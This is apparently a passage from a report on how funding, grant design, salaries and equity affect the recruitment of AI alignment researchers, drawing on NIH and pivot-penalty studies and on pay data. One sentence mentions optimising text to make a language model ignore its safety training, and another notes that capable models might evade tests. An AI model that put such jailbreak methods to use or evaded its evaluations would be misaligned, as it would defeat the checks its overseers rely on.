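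More money won't necessarily lead to more open calls, because someone has to read the applications. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and FAR.AI gave the same reason for accepting only nominated researchers. One $20 million grant to an institute takes far less of a grantmaker's time than 100 grants of $200,000 to professors she has never met. If foundations' budgets keep growing faster than their staff, researchers new to alignment will increasingly encounter that money as job advertisements from grantees.

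## What other sciences show about paying for a change of subject

No alignment funder has published how many researchers its grants drew from other subjects, so the best measurements come from other sciences. Economists have estimated how much extra money scientists need before they will apply for work outside their usual topic, and how well their work does when they switch. The two are related because a researcher who expects her early papers on a new subject to fail will want more money before she tries it.

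### The price of a small move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Most NIH grants support projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also sets money aside for chosen topics and publishes requests for applications, which work much like an alignment funder's request for proposals. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular subjects. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens.

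Myers needed to know how far each scientist would have to move to answer each call. He compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles:

*similarity of a and b = the sum, over all topics, of (weight in a × weight in b)*

*weight of a topic in a document = λ × √(1/f)*

Here *f* is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ rises with the number of times the topic comes up in this one. Both weights contain √(1/f), so a shared topic adds to two documents' similarity in proportion to 1/f, and a topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. Two papers that both discuss an obscure monkey virus are therefore very close, while two that both mention mice are barely closer than a random pair.

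Scientists mostly applied when a funding call was very close to their existing work. Being in the top percentile of similarity to the call's topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Scientists at the 80th percentile were closer to the topic than four-fifths of their colleagues, but this hardly affected whether they applied. Calls with more money also attracted more applications, but money had a much smaller effect than similarity.

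In the appendix to the published paper, Myers estimates that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected grant funding to move one standard deviation away from their current work (a standard deviation measures how much similarity typically varies between projects). His example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An easy next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. Testing a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV in monkeys would be one standard deviation further away, which is the average distance for NIH applicants. Few outsiders would call this a change of subject, since both projects test vaccines in the same animal.

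The dollar figure often cited for this result comes from the earlier working paper. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, equates the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year. Quadrupling a sum adds three times the original, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no dollar amount, only the conclusion that a small change takes a substantial amount of funding.

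NIH grants pay for a laboratory, and little of the money reaches the scientist personally, so neither figure measures the pay rise a machine learning researcher would need. Expected funding depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the award, so a funder could raise it by making more awards of the same size, at least until more scientists applied. A funder can also fill a call with the few scientists who already work close to the subject, provided there are enough of them, for about the usual amount of money and without having to persuade the typical scientist to switch.

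The choice of topics may also distort the estimate. If the NIH put more money into calls on subjects that scientists disliked, money would seem to have less effect than it does. Myers thinks the staff's habit of filling gaps contributes to this bias, while Congress may create the opposite bias, since patients' groups tend to lobby for research on diseases where the science is promising.

One clear advantage of targeted calls was that the scientists who pursued them were more productive, and Myers concludes that this may more than make up for the extra cost. The working paper concluded only that the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research were about equal. Productive scientists may pursue targeted calls because they have enough staff and reputation to take on another project. If so, an alignment funder that attracts them will get good research, but often from people who spend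 most of their time on something else.

Scientists also move into a subject for reasons other than money. Myers describes work by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that when a scientist died unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into that scientist's field, apparently because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. FAR.AI considers only people whom trusted experts nominate, which is a small barrier of the same type. Removing it would take staff time rather than larger grants.

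### How the work fares after a move

Myers observed scientists at the point of applying. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, followed the papers that researchers went on to publish. (*Nature* published a later version in 2025.) They count how often a researcher's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, do the same for the new paper, and compare the two lists:

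*pivot = 1 − (past · new) ÷ (length of past × length of new)*

The dot means multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite one machine learning conference, NeurIPS, 80 times and another, ICML, 60 times. Her new paper cites ICML 6 times and an economics journal 8 times. Only ICML appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 60 × 6 = 360. The lengths are 100 and 10, which makes the cosine 360 ÷ 1,000 = 0.36 and the pivot 0.64. That is close to the 2020 median of 0.60 for papers not about COVID-19.

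Hill and colleagues applied the measure to about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They called a paper high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

Some of this gap arises because different people make large and small pivots, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be high-impact than the rest of their work, and their largest were 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is about three-quarters of the 5.2-point gap across all papers. It is large relative to the 5% base rate, but most papers of either kind are still outside the top group.

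One explanation for the penalty is that readers in a new field don't know the author. The penalty was about 28% less steep when Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, so audience seems to matter but leaves most of the penalty unexplained. The author's lack of knowledge of the new field probably explains more. Papers with large pivots tended to combine sources in unusual ways but used few of the combinations that a field already relies on. A clever newcomer to alignment who skipped the existing literature would probably write a paper with the same weakness.

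The penalty for changing subject applies even to doctoral students, who have little reputation to lose. It was strong very early in a career and only slightly larger later on. A related study of biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, also compares researchers with themselves over time, and reports that one standard deviation more specialisation went with 25.7% more impact per paper. That reward shrank with experience, which suggests that senior researchers lose less by working across subjects. This is hard to reconcile with a penalty that grows slightly over a career, and it remains unclear whether a professor or her student loses more by making the same move.

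Researchers may also pivot because their old work was going badly, and that earlier problem, rather than the move, could explain weaker results afterwards. To address this, Hill and colleagues compared scientists who had cited a paper that its journal later retracted with scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the 146,744 affected scientists pivoted further, by 2.5 percentage points, and their rate of high-impact papers fell by 0.4 points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the changes were 3.7 and 0.7 points. This is better evidence that moving itself does harm, although a retraction also takes away results that scientists were building on, which could hurt their later papers even if they didn't pivot.

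An anonymous review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but objects that the rewards of pivoting may arrive late and that journals may be the wrong unit for measuring distance. Hill and colleagues had already tried longer citation periods and broader fields instead of journals, and found similar results. The review also objects that they explored the benefits of pivoting too little. This is harder to answer, because they scored papers one at a time and left open whether a researcher who sticks with a new subject eventually does as well as before.

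The measure suggests that the first papers after a change of subject should be the hardest. If the researcher in the example writes five papers like her new one, and her old papers still fall within the three-year period, the sixth has a pivot of 0.32, half that of the first. A one-year or two-year grant may therefore pay for a newcomer's weakest work and end as she becomes useful. A funder who judges newcomers by their first results will also tend to give up on them too early.

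### COVID-19 and the role of grants

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest recent parallel to a sudden rise in concern about AI, because a problem that very few scientists had worked on became urgent to nearly everyone. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers concerned COVID-19, and every field contributed some. Scientists who wrote these papers moved unusually far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82. COVID papers also had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal for their field, and many of the coauthors had never published with the researcher before.

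The papers were too new to judge by citation counts, so Hill and colleagues used the past record of the journal that accepted each one. COVID papers did much better than others overall because editors were eager to publish them, but researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work gained little from this. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than non-COVID papers with a median pivot or less. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results at every pivot size, but they did not eliminate the penalty for larger pivots.

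Grants had little to do with these moves. Across all research in 2020, the larger the pivot, the less likely a paper was to acknowledge a grant, and COVID papers were less likely to acknowledge one than other papers with pivots of the same size. Thousands of scientists evidently changed topic before any funder had paid them to, because the problem mattered or because they saw that journal editors wanted the work.

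This is weaker evidence than it seems that belief moves researchers more than money does. The scientists kept their salaries, and many had spare time because their laboratories were closed. Grant programmes take months to make awards, so the earliest papers could hardly have acknowledged new ones. Most importantly, writing a paper about COVID-19 is not switching in the sense used here, since most authors could return to their old subject the following year. The episode shows that researchers with secure incomes will try an urgent subject without a special grant, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stay for a decade.

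The pivot penalty appeared in papers with and without grants, both during the pandemic and in science generally. Money for students and computing doesn't replace knowledge of a field, so the expert contact that the Alignment Project offers its grantees looks more valuable than its small cost would suggest.

### What professors would do with a larger grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested whether a large enough grant would free professors to explore. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant they could spend on any research, and randomly varied its amount between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow.

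| Change | Professors choosing it | Effect of a larger grant |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | more likely |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | perhaps more likely |
| Work faster | 36% | less likely |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | perhaps less likely |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | no clear effect |

Myers and Tham estimate that going from the smallest grant to the largest would raise the share of professors who enlarge existing projects by about 8 percentage points and lower the share who try work less related to their current research by about 5. The second effect might be due to chance, given the number of comparisons they made, but there is no sign that bigger grants push professors towards new subjects. Myers and Tham suggest that a new direction needs scarce inputs, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, so professors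 can explore one with a small grant but would find it hard to spend a large grant on it.

Longer grants made no measurable difference to new directions either. They did make professors more willing to take risks, but only those with tenure, whose jobs are safe if a project fails. On average, professors would give up only about $57,000 of a grant worth roughly $780,000 to have it last another year. This doesn't refute the argument that short grants put newcomers off, because the extra year in the survey only gave professors longer to spend the same money, whereas a renewal brings both time and money. The professors also weren't being asked to stake their careers on an unfamiliar field.

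Only about 3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, although those who did had similar publication and grant records to those who didn't. The professors also reported only what they intended to do, and those who plan to take more risks may not do so. Still, the survey suggests that a funder can't rely on the size or length of a grant alone to draw professors into alignment. It also gives some support to small exploratory grants for people new to the subject and large ones for those who have already begun.

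### How far alignment is from machine learning

All this evidence comes from sciences in general or from biomedicine, where changing direction can require new equipment. Myers notes that single items often cost more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher who takes up interpretability uses the same processors, programming libraries and, in many cases, models as before, and can submit the results to the same conferences. In the earlier example, an alignment paper that cited NeurIPS 8 times and ICML 6 times would cite them in the same proportions as the researcher's past work, so its pivot would be zero.

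That zero is partly a fault of the measure, which can't detect a change of subject inside a conference that publishes everything from robotics to learning theory. But it is also partly accurate, because her reviewers will know her methods and her colleagues will still be able to read her papers.

Robustness and interpretability researchers, then, can often move into alignment without changing their subject much. Someone who has studied adversarial examples (small changes to an image that make a classifier fail) can use similar optimisation methods to search for text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. They mostly have to learn which failures matter and how a capable model might evade the test.

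Theoretical alignment is a much bigger change of subject for the same people. A typical question is how to guarantee that a system more capable than its overseers will keep pursuing what they intended. The field has no agreed benchmark, researchers still dispute how to state the problem, and some of the important literature is essays and forum posts. An experimentalist would be starting almost from nothing, but a complexity theorist might not be, which is why it made sense for UK AISI to sort the Alignment Project's questions by discipline.

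The earlier invented example, in which switching cost everyone $50,000 a year, shows how much this could matter. Suppose instead that moving to a nearby topic costs $10,000 and moving to a distant one costs $150,000, while safety jobs still pay $200,000 and current jobs pay $300,000.

| | Pay needed for a near topic | Pay needed for a far topic |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded (values the work at $200,000) | $110,000 | $250,000 |
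| Unpersuaded (values it at $20,000) | $290,000 | $430,000 |

At $200,000, the persuaded researchers will all take posts in near topics and refuse the far ones, even though they believe in the cause. The theory posts will stay empty because the work is too far from what these researchers know, but a funder might conclude that too few people care about the risk. Some people will value theory more highly because they think it is more important, which would narrow the difference.

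Growing demand for safety research should also help researchers who switch to it. Safety's share of accepted machine learning papers has risen more than tenfold since 2020, so newcomers have a growing audience, as COVID researchers did. If the pandemic is a guide, those who move to a nearby topic will keep most of that advantage, but those who move to a distant one will lose much of it to inexperience. Language models may also have made switching easier by making expertise in older methods less useful, so that researchers are less reluctant to leave it behind.

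Small changes of subject are also easy to fake or reverse, which is a problem for funders. A researcher who already planned to study robustness can add a paragraph about AI risk to her introduction and apply. She hasn't lied, and the work may be useful, but the grant has changed very little. It is therefore hardest to show that money made a difference for the researchers who are cheapest to recruit. A professor who spends three years learning an unfamiliar theory, by contrast, has almost certainly changed course.

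Nobody has yet estimated how much money it takes to get machine learning researchers to change subject, but the method exists. UK AISI could measure how close each Alignment Project applicant's earlier papers are to the topics in the call, and do the same for a sample of conference authors who never applied. If applications fell as sharply with distance from the topics as they did at the NIH, adding topics close to existing research would bring in more people than offering larger grants.

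## Salaries and who they attract

Studies of grants don't show how researchers respond to a rise in their own pay, and pay in AI varies enormously. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, estimates that a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate) earns about $50,000 a year, while a few stars at frontier AI companies earn more than $30 million. An alignment salary that is a large rise for one recruit can therefore be a large pay cut for another.

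### What each employer pays

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco, plus company shares. Taro's *research engineer scientist alignment science*, a summary of another version of the advertisement on a careers site, lists $280,000 to $625,000, and an earlier copy from Anthropic lists $315,000 to $340,000. The range depends partly on how many levels of seniority an employer covers in one advertisement, so the drop from the $625,000 maximum doesn't mean that anyone's pay fell. Anthropic offered £250,000 to £270,000 for a job with matching requirements.

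Government institutes can't offer shares, and civil service rules hold their salaries down. UK AISI raises its pay with an allowance for technical skill. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a repost of one of the institute's advertisements, lists a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the top level, a total of £145,000. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to another repost on Jobs Radar, and the employer adds a pension contribution of 28.97%. If that applies only to the base salary, as is usual in the civil service, it is worth almost £20,000 a year at the top level. For comparison, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered research associates £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates up to £58,482.

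The American counterpart of UK AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a federal agency, and federal pay for senior specialists in Washington ranged from about $121,000 to $195,200 in 2025. Pay varies more at safety nonprofits. FAR.AI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, advertised research jobs in 2025 with salaries from roughly $100,000 to £200,000.

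| Post | Yearly salary | Company shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, US | $37,000 | none | National Science Foundation fellowship, 2025 |
| Doctoral student, UK | £20,780 | none | research councils' minimum, 2025–26 |
| Postdoc, US | about $50,000 | none | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Postdoc, UK | £45,505 to £58,482 | none | The Alan Turing Institute, 2026 |
| Computer science professor, US | roughly $120,000 to $200,000 for nine months | none | approximate range from assistant to full professor |
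| Safety nonprofit researcher | roughly $100,000 to $260,000 | usually none | advertisements, 2025 |
| US government specialist | about $121,000 to $195,200 | none | federal scale, 2025 |
| UK AISI researcher | £65,000 to £145,000 | none | Jobs Radar |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | $350,000 to $500,000 | yes, amount unpublished | Anthropic |
| Typical researcher, frontier company | about $1 million in all | included | Epoch AI's estimate |
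| Star researcher | over $30 million in all | included | Epoch AI's estimate |

A few packages are much larger than those in the last row. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Another Meta recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Recruits usually have to stay for the whole term to receive sums like these in full.

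Epoch AI explains the stars' pay with an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability lead to very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace the best one. If a company had enough computing power for ten big experiments, a star might learn something from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help much, because they would learn from the same two, and with a billion users the third is worth a great deal of money. The essay also lists reasons for high pay that have little to do with talent, including a recruit's knowledge of rivals' secrets.

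### What the stock market listing did

Kabir calculates that Anthropic spent about $107,000 per employee per month on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.28 million a year. That average includes salespeople as well as scientists. Anthropic advertises salaries of up to $500,000 for alignment researchers, so shares probably account for much of the total.

Those shares became far easier to value on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's stock began trading after the company sold shares to investors at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units held by staff. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, such as staying for a given time. The $232.5 billion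 pool averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

Few employees held close to the average amount. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee probably held close to $10 million. The average also does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, but at the average price of $2.91 reported by Cameron, this lowers the total by only about $5 billion.

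New recruits get none of this past gain. By 30 November the shares had risen to about $105, which valued the company at $1.35 trillion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). Shares that option holders could buy for $2.91 were worth 28 times as much on the day of the listing. For a new recruit's shares to do equally well, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $38 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. The listing does give recruits certainty, because shares that trade every day are nearly as good as cash, while shares in a private company may be worthless or impossible to sell.

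The listing may keep some existing staff in place and free others to leave, depending on how many of their shares they already own. Suppose a researcher's contract gives her a batch of shares each year for four years, each worth $1 million when she signed, and the price has since tripled. The shares due next year are now worth $3 million, and she loses them if she leaves, so they count as present pay in the condition for switching. But she keeps the shares she has already earned wherever she works, and they make a nonprofit salary easier to live on, which should reduce the weight she gives to pay.

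Any departures will take time to appear. Non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If many alignment researchers move from Anthropic to nonprofits in 2027, people may attribute the moves to an increase in nonprofit pay that year when the actual cause was money from the shares.

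### Who gets a rise and who takes a cut

Rearranging the earlier condition for switching gives the least a researcher must value safety work, in dollars a year, before she will take a post:

*value needed = best alternative pay + switching cost − safety pay*

The next table uses the $50,000 switching cost from the earlier example and rounded pay from the first table. In the two rows for moves within a company, shares are either included on both sides or left out of both, so they don't affect the difference.

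| Move | Best alternative | Safety pay | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc with no other offer, to a company safety team | $50,000 | $350,000 | none |
| Postdoc with a company capabilities offer, to that company's safety team | $350,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Professor to a nonprofit | $150,000 | $200,000 | none |
| Company scientist to her employer's safety team | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
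| Company scientist to a nonprofit | $1 million | $200,000 | $850,000 |
| Company scientist to the top level at UK AISI | $1 million | $190,000 | $860,000 |

A postdoc with no other offer would take the company safety job even if she disliked the work, because her pay would rise sevenfold. However, a postdoc who can get that job can often also get one making models more capable. High company pay draws her out of a university, but it gives her no reason to choose alignment over another team at the same company. She takes the safety job only if she values the work enough to justify changing subject.

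Universities are most likely to lose the young researchers who are most in demand. Sanders and Schneier report a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That comparison combines the effects of youth and citations, so either alone may have a smaller effect, and researchers may move for better equipment rather than higher pay. Even so, a university alignment group should expect to lose its best young researchers to companies, whether or not they then stay in alignment.

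The professor's row makes the move look easier than it is. She would give up tenure and the summers that her nine-month salary leaves free for paid research or consulting. A short-lived nonprofit would have to offer well over $200,000 to make up for losing a job she can keep until she retires.

A nonprofit's pay rise is unlikely to attract a company scientist unless it is very large. If the nonprofit doubled its salary to $400,000, she would still have to value the work at $650,000 a year. Going from $1 million to $200,000 is an 80% cut, while the biologists in Stern's study gave up about 25% to be able to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tries to make up some of the gap by offering influence. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for the model transparency team, offers "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Some jobs also have requirements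 that higher pay can't remove, such as the Strategic Awareness post, which requires security clearance and at least two years' residence in the UK.

Whether a salary is competitive therefore depends on the recruit. A nonprofit that offers $250,000 can compete with universities, government and the lower end of ordinary software jobs. It can compete with frontier companies only for people who already care a great deal about the work or already have enough money.

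### Safety and capabilities pay in one company

*Senior research scientist reward models*, another Anthropic advertisement, reposted by Inference Jobs, has the same salary range as the alignment job, $350,000 to $500,000. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which favours high-scoring answers. Improving one can make a product more useful as well as better behaved, so the job is partly safety work and partly capabilities work. A job in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, would make a cleaner comparison. Equal ranges also don't guarantee equal pay, because the two teams could hire at different levels or grant different numbers of shares.

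There is some other evidence that Anthropic treats recruits alike. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the company has a standard process for pay and doesn't negotiate offers. This leaves managers less room to pay more for whichever skill is in demand. Pay for alignment and other machine learning work is probably similar at ordinary levels but different at the top. Meta's $250 million offer went to a founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, and no alignment researcher is known to have had an offer of that size.

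If a company does pay its safety researchers as much as its other researchers, a scientist there can transfer to the safety team without losing money. Transfers are then far cheaper than any other way of bringing experienced people into alignment, and salary differences can't explain how the company's researchers are split between safety and other work. Managers determine this split when they choose how many safety posts to create.

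Equal pay is also slightly surprising. If many researchers would accept less to work on safety, a company could pay safety staff less and still fill its posts. In that case, a company that pays both groups the same should attract more applicants for its safety jobs than for equally demanding jobs elsewhere. An employer could check this in its own records. If it found no difference, either few applicants prefer safety work or the effort of learning a new subject offsets that preference.

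Shares create a conflict of interest that salaries don't. If an alignment researcher with $10 million in company stock finds a problem that delays a new model, and the delay lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $500,000, the highest yearly salary in the alignment advertisement. She may report the problem anyway, and she would lose more if the model caused a disaster. But a government researcher who found the same problem would have no money at stake.

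### Whether high pay attracts the wrong people

The usual objection to high pay is that it attracts people who don't care about the mission. Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about this. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons. One candidate recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero.

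It is hard to learn much from the answers. Mills notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and anyone with a coach can work out what the company hopes to hear. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy, and the interviewer didn't seem to like it. The question may therefore exclude people who admit they care about money and let in those who hide it.

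Economists have tested the objection with real jobs. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. The programme recruited at 106 sites, each randomly assigned to advertise a wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants who had earned more in earlier jobs and did better on intelligence tests, and they scored no lower on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. The programme also chose at random which applicants received offers. By measuring who accepted, the economists estimated that willingness to take the job had an elasticity of about 2 with respect to pay.

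In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues found a more complicated result in Zambia. The government was recruiting health workers for a new rural post in 48 districts. The posters emphasised career prospects in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half, and the salary was the same everywhere. The career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but only because of differences among the less able applicants, whom recruiters mostly turned down. The people hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by 25%. All the recruits learned the same things about the job once hired, so the difference came from who had applied.

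In Uganda, Deserranno (2019) found that higher pay put off the people an employer most wanted. Her study, *Financial Incentives as Signals*, examined how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited health promoters for villages that had never had one. Promoters visit households, give advice and earn money by selling health products. Recruiters quoted different likely earnings in different villages, all within the range promoters might really earn. Higher figures brought more applicants and made posts easier to fill. But villagers who heard them thought the job did less for the community, and fewer people who had been generous in a donation exercise applied. The generous recruits stayed longer and did better work.

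The results from Mexico and Uganda seem most likely to differ because the Mexican applicants knew more about the job. They knew fairly well what a government job involves, so a higher wage only made it more attractive. Ugandan villagers were hearing about a new job that combined charity with selling, and they used the pay to guess whether the charity or the selling mattered more. The studies also measured motivation differently, which may have contributed. People who want a government job have a reason to give noble answers on a questionnaire, and those answers don't cost them money as a donation would.

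The result in Zambia differs because of how employers chose among the applicants. A bigger, more mixed group does no harm if recruiters can pick out the able applicants and those applicants care as much as before. Ugandan villages often had only a few candidates, so discouraging one good person could change who got the job. The Zambian study also varied the promise of a career rather than pay, and career prospects might appeal to people who want to do good on a larger scale.

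Alignment jobs resemble each of these in some ways. Companies test candidates' technical ability thoroughly, as the Zambian recruiters did, and a salary won't much change an established employer's reputation. But a machine learning researcher who has never read about alignment is more like the Ugandan villagers. If she sees a $500,000 safety job at a company racing its rivals, she may reasonably conclude that "safety" means protecting a product. A new nonprofit that offers very high salaries could give a similar impression, so it would do well to explain its research before mentioning pay.

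None of the experiments tested pay differences as large as those in AI. The higher Mexican wage was a third more than the lower one, while a postdoc's pay can rise sevenfold. A third more pay may attract better people without changing why they come, but seven times as much may attract people who would never otherwise have considered the work. Counting household visits is also easier than judging whether someone has chosen the right alignment problem. An employer that can't check the work has more to lose from hiring someone who doesn't care about the result.

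Stern's biologists are closer to machine learning researchers in training and pay, but Myers notes that Stern's method assumes that all the offers are equally serious, that scientists with several offers resemble those with one, and that employers agree about how good each scientist is. To repeat the study for alignment, an economist would need people who held a safety offer and a capabilities offer at the same time.

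Anthropic may already know many such people. According to Fore, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined for such a reason. But a chief executive has an interest in saying this, and new recruits have an interest in agreeing. The sizes of the offers they refused would be much better evidence. If recruits regularly accepted 25% less pay than they were offered elsewhere, that would measure what Anthropic's reputation is worth to them, but if Anthropic's offer was usually the highest, their stated reasons would be weak evidence.

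### The dispute over market rates

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether nonprofits should match company pay. One side thinks good researchers are so valuable that saving on their salaries loses more than it saves. Some evidence for this comes from effective altruism, the charitable movement that paid for much early AI safety work. In a 2018 survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, leaders of organisations in the movement valued keeping a recent senior hire at millions of dollars. If such figures are even roughly right, an extra $200,000 a year to keep someone is cheap. But these employers were valuing people they had just chosen, and it is easier to turn down a hypothetical payment for losing a hire than a real one.

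OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, went furthest in this direction. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, its reasons included the cost of computing and of attracting and keeping talented people. Staff could now own a stake in the company's success. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. At the time, staff were soon due to be able to sell shares at a high valuation. Many employees surely supported Altman for other reasons, but critics of share-based pay can point out that almost everyone took the side that also protected their financial interests.

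Others fear that generous pay attracts people who are good at sounding committed. Ben Kuhn, a software executive who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2022 that the greatest danger of free spending in effective altruism was grift. Once a movement is known to have plenty of money, people learn to say what its funders like to hear, and funders who want to trust each other are slow to notice. The risk is greater for loosely supervised grants than for jobs that involve months of technical tests and daily work with colleagues, though it should still worry a funder who has to hire quickly.

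Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the AI safety forum LessWrong, settled on paying about 30% less than its staff could earn in industry. Accepting lower pay is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer, because nobody can fake it. But lower pay also selects for people who can afford it. A researcher with children and no savings may have to turn down a job that a former company engineer with $10 million in shares could accept, even if the researcher cares more about alignment.

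As in the earlier example, extra recruits cost more than their own salaries if existing staff get the higher rate too. Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $200,000 and the Mexican elasticity of 2 applies. Raising pay by half, to $300,000, would multiply the number willing to work there by 1.5² = 2.25, from 20 to 45. The wage bill would rise from $4 million to $13.5 million, an increase of $380,000 for each of the 25 extra researchers. The elasticity for alignment researchers could be very different, and it will be close to zero for company scientists who would need $650,000 more.

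Epoch AI's account of why star researchers earn so much gives nonprofits a reason to pay exceptional researchers well, but also a reason not to match companies' offers. A working alignment method could spread to every user of a model, and a second-rate theorist may be no substitute for a first-rate one. But companies also pay for advantages that a nonprofit has no use for, such as a rival's secrets or a slightly better chance of winning a race, and Epoch AI notes that a race could push pay above the work's value to society. A nonprofit that matched such an offer would be spending charitable money on things it doesn't need.

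Resolution's compromise is to pay high salaries without matching the equity that companies offer. This should work for professors, postdocs and government researchers, who would earn more there than they do now. It could also suit company researchers who have already made enough from their shares that they don't need more equity.

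## New posts at AI companies and government institutes

A job in a safety team brings more than a salary. A researcher on a grant works on one project for a fixed time, often in a department where nobody else studies alignment. A permanent post lets her spread the cost of switching over more years, among colleagues who already know the subject. Google DeepMind, which advertised jobs in its AGI Safety and Alignment Team in 2026, also offers frontier models, information about how the company made them, and a lot of computing power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

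Access to models matters most for questions about training. A university researcher can send prompts to a released model and study its answers. But to learn which stage of training made the model behave safely, she would need copies from before and after each stage, and companies rarely share those for their best models. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes research of this kind on Gemini, Google's main model. By contrast, UK AISI offers computing power to its Challenge Fund grantees only case by case.

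These benefits also come with most other research jobs at the same companies, so, like high pay, they draw researchers out of universities more than into safety research.

A permanent post also guarantees less than tenure does, because a company can close a team or change what it works on even if everyone on the team keeps a job.

### Safety teams at the companies

No frontier company regularly publishes a count of its safety researchers. The available figures come from former staff, recruiters and outsiders, who count different things.

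| Company | Date | Safety staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | early 2024 | about 30 | former employee's estimate, AGI safety only |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | about 16 | the same |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | the team's own estimate, AGI safety only |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | about 40 | outside estimate, technical safety research |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | about 30 | the same |
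| OpenAI | September 2025 | about 15 | the same |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 200 | columnist's count, safety roles of any kind |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | March 2026 | about 170 | the rest of the columnist's total |

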